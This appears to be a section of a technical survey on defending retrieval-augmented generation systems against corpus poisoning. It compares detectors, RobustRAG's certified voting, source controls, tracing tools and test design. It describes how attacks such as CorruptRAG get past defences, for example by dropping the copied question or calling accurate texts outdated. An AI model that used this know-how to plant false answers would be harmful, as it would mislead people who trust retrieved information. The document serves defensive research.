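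Duplicate removal is weaker still and did not lower PoisonedRAG's ASR. Zou and colleagues deleted texts with identical SHA-256 hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a text's exact contents, so changing one character is enough to escape the filter.

### Detectors and unfamiliar crafting models

A language model can judge directly whether retrieved text is poison. *When Context Bites* (2026) compares four models that received no training for this task. The table gives the AUC on three sets of questions that require combining facts.

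| Model used as detector | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

As poison detectors, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B did little better than guessing, even though their F1 scores were 0.68 to 0.70. F1 combines how much poison a detector finds with how often its alarms are correct, and a detector that flags everything would score 0.67 if half the test cases were poisoned.

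The paper describes these results as inverse scaling, meaning that larger models are worse at detecting poison. The evidence for this is weak, because the biggest gap is between two models of almost the same size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The results do show that an operator can't assume a newer or larger model will be a better detector.

*When Context Bites* proposes a detector called D-SCAN, which outperformed all four. D-SCAN monitors the generator's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the context contributes to the next token, and detects a collapse of this attention at the level of whole documents. It doesn't rely on the style of the crafting model, but it requires access to the generator's internal values, which an operator who rents a hosted model usually doesn't have.

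*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) introduces TRACE, a detector that finds words that recur across the retrieved texts and influence the generator unusually strongly. It then checks whether these words change the answer. The paper acknowledges that TRACE is less sensitive when the attacker plants few texts, but argues that such attacks also succeed less often. That is true of PoisonedRAG, but CorruptRAG succeeded 92% to 98% of the time against GPT-4o-mini with only one planted text per question.

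None of these results shows whether a detector trained on one model's poison would catch another's. A direct test would be to train the detector on text from some crafting models and measure how much poison it catches from others. TRACE's evaluation instead covers a range of victim models, which shows whether the method works across those models but not whether it works on text from an unfamiliar crafting model.

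Whether a detector still works when the attacker switches language models probably depends on what it has learned. If it was trained on PoisonedRAG texts from GPT-4, it might recognise GPT-4's phrasing, the question copied into the text or a claim that contradicts the other texts. GPT-4's phrasing could disappear if the attacker switches models, and the attacker can remove the copied question without switching. The contradiction is harder to remove because the attacker needs it to plant a false answer.

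Mohanty and colleagues showed how easily an attacker can remove such a clue. TriShieldRAG checks each document when it enters the database, re-ranks the retrieved texts by estimated trustworthiness, and compares the answers of its three models. The whole system cut the attack success rate of PoisonedRAG's original texts on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%.

They then removed the copied question and gave each document a plausible title, but kept the false passage unchanged. All 500 documents got past the entry check. With the defence, the ASR was 62% on Natural Questions and 85% on HotpotQA, compared with 56% and 86% without it. The crafting model and the false claims were the same, so the earlier near-perfect result had depended on the layout of the original attack.

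### Instructions, rewording and added facts

A detector that looks for instructions can miss every poisoned text that only makes a claim. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini check each retrieved text for explicit instructions. It flagged 95% of the injected instructions on Natural Questions but only 10% of CorruptRAG's texts. On HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, it flagged 96% and 83% of the injected instructions but none of the CorruptRAG texts.

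According to the published figures, the detector wrongly flagged 1% of clean texts in the injected-instruction tests and about 20% in the CorruptRAG tests. The clean texts should have been nearly the same in both, so the higher figure may be a calculation error.

Zhang and colleagues also added a line to the system prompt telling the generator to ignore any instructions that followed. With GPT-4-turbo, this lowered the injected instruction's success rate by 15 to 20 percentage points. CorruptRAG's success rate changed by no more than three points, because it uses a false statement about which answer is current rather than an instruction.

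Rewording the question before retrieval has had mixed results. It lowered the ASR of PoisonedRAG's copied-question texts by 6 to 12 points in the original experiments. Hu and colleagues report that slight rewording could halve the success of earlier attacks in their system, which splits documents and where a small change in ranking may have been enough to keep the poison from being retrieved. An attacker who expects rewording can train for it, as the attacker in Confundo does.

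Adding accurate texts to outweigh the poisoned ones worked much better against PoisonedRAG than against CorruptRAG. The table shows the ASR before and after Zhang and colleagues added five accurate texts per question, all written by GPT-4o-mini.

| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 69% → 14% | 83% → 1% | 69% → 17% |
| CorruptRAG, fixed template | 97% → 80% | 98% → 74% | 92% → 72% |
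| CorruptRAG, rewritten by a model | 95% → 81% | 97% → 74% | 96% → 77% |

According to the paper's text, this defence reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate to 1%, but that figure applies only to HotpotQA. CorruptRAG, which describes the accurate texts as outdated, still succeeded on about three-quarters of the questions.

The defence also requires the operator to know the question and its correct answer in advance. A company could do this for its prices or safety instructions, but not for every question people might ask a web search system. For a short list of critical facts, it may be simpler to store approved answers outside the searchable database and return them directly.

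### Filtering texts that disagree

TrustRAG groups the retrieved texts by embedding similarity and removes those that appear inconsistent with other evidence or with what the model learned in training. It can also remove a lot of accurate text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, which proposes a competing defence, reports the following error rates for TrustRAG.

| Situation | Poison missed | Clean text wrongly flagged |
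|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no attack | – | 21% |
| Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG | 6% | 55% |
| MS-MARCO, no attack | – | 47% |
| MS-MARCO, PoisonedRAG | 8% | 67% |

A filter that misses only 6% of the poison but discards more than half of the clean texts can leave the generator without the evidence for a correct answer. The filter would still look excellent if judged only by the attack success rate (ASR), which does not measure that loss. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) also criticises aggressive filtering for losing useful evidence when the database contains little poison, and adds that majority voting often fails when it contains a lot.

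*ReliabilityRAG* (2025) presents a defence for web search that keeps a set of documents that do not contradict each other. The defence also samples from the search results, so a malicious page ranked 25th or 50th seldom reaches the final set. In a test with an injected instruction adapted to the defence, the malicious page passed the contradiction check more often but did less harm when it reached a system without the defence. An attacker may have to make a false claim vaguer to keep it from contradicting the other pages, and a vaguer claim is less likely to change the answer.

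Zhurekbay and colleagues tested TrustRAG and four other defences on newer generators, against attacks with one planted text. The other four were rewording the question, instructing the generator to be sceptical (InstructRAG), answering separately from each group of texts (RobustRAG) and comparing the texts with the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG). The defences lowered the ASR, but some attacks still worked against each one in some settings.

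### Answering from each text separately

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence that limits how much any retrieved text can affect the answer. Its method, "isolate-then-aggregate", divides the retrieved texts into separate groups, by default one text per group. The generator answers the question once from each group, and the system then combines the answers. A poison text can change the answer from its own group, but the generator never reads it alongside the texts in the other groups.

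This separation allows a mathematical guarantee for multiple-choice questions. Suppose the system retrieves *k* texts and the attacker controls at most $k'$ of them. The planted texts push out at most the $k'$ lowest-ranked clean texts, so the top $k-k'$ clean texts remain. If $v_1$ of the remaining texts support the leading answer and $v_2$ support the runner-up, the attacker cannot change the result as long as

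$$v_1 - v_2 > k'$$

For example, a system retrieves ten texts and the attacker controls one. Of the other nine, six support answer A and three answer B. The attacker can add one vote to B, but A still wins by six to four. This holds whether GPT-4, a small open model or a person wrote the poison, and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

If the attacker controls two texts, the ninth clean text also drops out. If that text supported A, the remaining clean votes are five to three, and two false votes produce a tie, so there is no guarantee. With five poison texts out of ten, no guarantee is possible, because even five unanimous clean votes don't outnumber five false ones.

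The guarantee also assumes that the clean texts support the right answer. If most of them repeat the same mistake, the vote will return it. An attacker who edits existing pages may be harder to stop than one who adds new ones, because the edited text can replace a high-ranked source instead of the lowest-ranked one.

Short written answers need a different way of counting, since "Everest" and "Mount Everest" are the same answer. RobustRAG takes the keywords from each separate answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer. It keeps only keywords that appear at least $\min(\alpha n, \beta)$ times, where *n* is the number of groups that produced an answer. The generator then answers the question from those keywords alone.

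Xiang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and $\beta$ to 3 for short answers. If all ten groups produce an answer, a keyword has to appear twice, so a false name from a single text is dropped. If only five do, the threshold falls to one and the false name gets through. RobustRAG therefore protects a well-documented subject better than an obscure one, for which few texts contain any answer.

The next table shows their results with Llama-2-7B as the generator, ten retrieved texts and at most one poison text. "Guaranteed" is the share of questions whose answer would stay correct whatever the poison text contained.

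| Measure | RealtimeQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without defence or attack | 61% | 57% |
| Correct with RobustRAG, no attack | 64% | 56% |
| Guaranteed correct with RobustRAG | 34% | 31% |
| Correct under PoisonedRAG, no defence | 9% | 33% |
| Correct under PoisonedRAG, with RobustRAG | 64% | 55% |
| ASR of PoisonedRAG, no defence | 76% | 38% |
| ASR of PoisonedRAG, with RobustRAG | 11% | 9% |

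RobustRAG kept most answers correct under PoisonedRAG, but it could guarantee only about a third of answers. The guarantee covers the worst possible text, whereas PoisonedRAG is one particular attack. The poison may not have caused every false answer counted in the ASR of 9% to 11%, since a system can give a wrong answer without any attack.

RobustRAG reduced accuracy slightly for short answers and more for longer ones. When Llama-2-7B wrote biographies, the keyword version lowered the score given by a language-model judge from 72 to 62 out of 100. A version that combines the probabilities of each next token lowered it by about one point at its mildest setting. In tests with Mistral-7B, RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an ordinary system.

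RobustRAG is poorly suited to questions that require facts from two documents. If one text names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither alone is enough to answer where the director was born. Putting more texts in each group makes it more likely that both facts are together, but it also leaves fewer votes, so one poison text can spoil a larger share of them. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such questions into simpler ones and applying RobustRAG to each.

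TriShieldRAG shows why the separation matters, because its three models vote after reading the same texts. Mohanty and colleagues expected its later stages to hold until half of the retrieved texts were poison, but the measured limits were 21%, 25% and 56% on three databases. In one test, the attack succeeded on 13% of the questions when one text in five was poison and on 42% when two in five were.

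Cordon-MAS, another defence that Mohanty and colleagues describe, keeps the raw texts away from the model that writes the answer. One model extracts individual claims from the documents, a second compares claims from different sources, and the answering model receives only the verified claims. This requires three or four model calls in sequence for every question. Cordon-MAS should stop a persuasive style or a hidden instruction from reaching the answering model, but a false claim that appears in several sources could still pass the comparison.

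### Controlling who can add texts

All of these methods become less reliable as the attacker's share of the retrieved texts grows. Controls on sources reduce that share before retrieval begins. An operator can restrict who may write to the database, review new documents before adding them, and exclude sites with no known owner. Halving an attacker's chance of getting a text into the database also halves the chance that the whole attack succeeds, provided the other steps stay the same.

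Reviewers should check a document's claims against an independent source and not rely on how the text reads. Participants in an earlier study were mostly worse at spotting false text written by ChatGPT than false text written by humans, so a review based on style could favour attackers who use a good crafting model. Checking claims takes longer than judging style, and holding documents back for review also delays accurate news. An operator can reduce the burden by reviewing only documents about subjects where a false answer would do serious harm.

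The system also needs to count sources, because an attacker can publish the same claim many times. By default, RobustRAG gives each retrieved text one vote, so six pages on one website could outvote four independent sources. An operator could limit each website to one retrieved text, which would force the attacker to control several websites. Counting website names is still not enough, because the Foundation to Battle Injustice's material appeared across a network of sites.

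TriShieldRAG gives more weight to documents from trusted sources when it re-ranks the retrieved texts. This can help only if the trust labels are reliable. A label such as "Wikipedia" covers both an edit made a minute ago and a paragraph that has survived for years. An attacker who compromises an employee's account can also give a false document a trusted label. Recording the account, time and revision of each text would give the operator more information than the site's name alone.

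Security guidance recommends similar controls. OWASP, a software-security non-profit, includes vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. It advises operators to accept data only from trusted and verified sources, audit the knowledge database regularly and keep tamper-proof logs of retrieval. RAG poisoning also appears in MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and in the 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute.

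### Tracing a false answer to its source

When poison gets through, the operator has to find and remove it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from a wrong answer that someone has reported. A language model judges whether each candidate text was designed to produce that answer. The operator can then delete the texts responsible without searching the entire database for signs of a particular crafting model.

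The paper also tests attackers who know how RAGForensics works. RAGForensics still identified poisoned texts when attackers added a sentence claiming that the text would lead to the correct answer. Putting the correct answer inside the poisoned text was a more serious problem, because it could lead the judge to classify the text as harmless. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG already name the correct answer to dismiss it, so tracing tools need tests on those attacks in particular.

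Deleting an entire document can also remove accurate information, especially if the attacker changed only one sentence on a long page. Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, try to find the exact passage. Their system, RAGCharacter, works in two stages:

1. While answering questions, the system logs the documents it retrieved, the boundaries of each piece and the exact text that went into the generator's context.
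2. After someone reports a bad answer, the system masks suspicious passages one at a time and asks the generator the same question again. If the bad answer disappears, the masked passage probably contributed to it.

The method works with a hosted generator because it needs only the generator's answers. Cui and Liu tested it on two question sets, five attack families and six generators, and report that it had the best overall balance between finding poisoned text and not flagging clean text. It may have more trouble when several poisoned texts support the same answer, since masking one leaves the others in place. The operator would then have to mask several passages together, which takes more calls to the generator.

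Tracing also depends on someone noticing the error. A user who receives a confidently worded false answer with a citation may never report it. Cui and Liu assume that reports are honest, but an attacker could report accurate answers to get the texts behind them removed, so the operator should check a disputed claim independently before deleting anything. Once the operator has confirmed one poison text, they can use records of its origin to inspect everything else from the same account or site.

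### Testing a defence on unfamiliar writers

A defence that stops PoisonedRAG texts written by GPT-4 might fail against texts that come from another model, use another layout or make another kind of claim. An evaluation has to vary these separately to show which change caused a failure. It also has to include questions that are not attacked, because a defence can itself cause errors.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) compares answers to the same questions with and without poison, and with and without the defence. On HotpotQA and Natural Questions, existing defences prevented some attacks but also caused the system to give the attacker's target answer to some questions where the undefended system had not. Suppose a defence lowers the number of successful attacks from 40 to 25 out of 100. The ASR is 25% whether the defence prevented 15 attacks and caused no new failures,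 or prevented 20 and caused five.

Dahal and Xiong also distinguish between an answer that merely mentions the false claim and one that endorses it, and found that the scoring method could change which defence came out ahead. The following procedure combines their matched comparison with a grid of models:

1. Choose four language models from different developers, and use each of them both as a crafting model and as a generator. Add a fixed template as a fifth source of poison, so that the results include an attacker without a model.
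2. Give every writer the same questions, correct answers and target answers, and plant the same number of texts. Test fluent poison and optimised poison separately.
3. Use poison from only two of the four crafting models to train the defence and set its thresholds. Keep the other two for the final test.
4. Repeat the tests with three retrievers, including one that searches by keyword, and record how often each retriever returns the poison.
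5. Run every question with and without poison, and with and without the defence. Record correct answers, endorsed false answers, other errors and refusals, together with the time each answer takes.
6. Give a separate attacker full knowledge of the defence and let them change the wording, layout and number of texts.

The main result for a detector is how much poison it catches from the two held-out crafting models at the same false-alarm rate. If it catches 95% from the familiar models and 60% from the held-out ones, it has probably learned features of the familiar models' writing. A similar drop when the attacker removes the copied question would suggest that it has learned the layout of the poisoned texts. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes thousands of clean texts, because a 1% rate would produce only about seven false alarms in 680.

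The number of questions depends on the difference that matters to the operator. To distinguish an ASR of 90% from one of 85%, with independent samples, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the usual approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.90\times0.10+0.85\times0.15)}{(0.90-0.85)^2} \approx 680$$

Each cell of the grid therefore needs about 680 questions, compared with the 100 used in many published experiments. Five sources of poison, four generators and three retrievers give 60 poisoned cells and 12 clean ones. Running all of them with and without the defence would take about 98,000 answers. Testing all five sources with one retriever first would take about 33,000.

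Using the same questions in every condition can reduce the number needed. Suppose the attack succeeds only in the first condition on 6% of questions and only in the second on 1%, so the results differ on 7%. The success rates are still five points apart, but a paired test would need only about 220 questions to detect this. An operator can estimate the rate of disagreement in a small trial before deciding how many questions to run.
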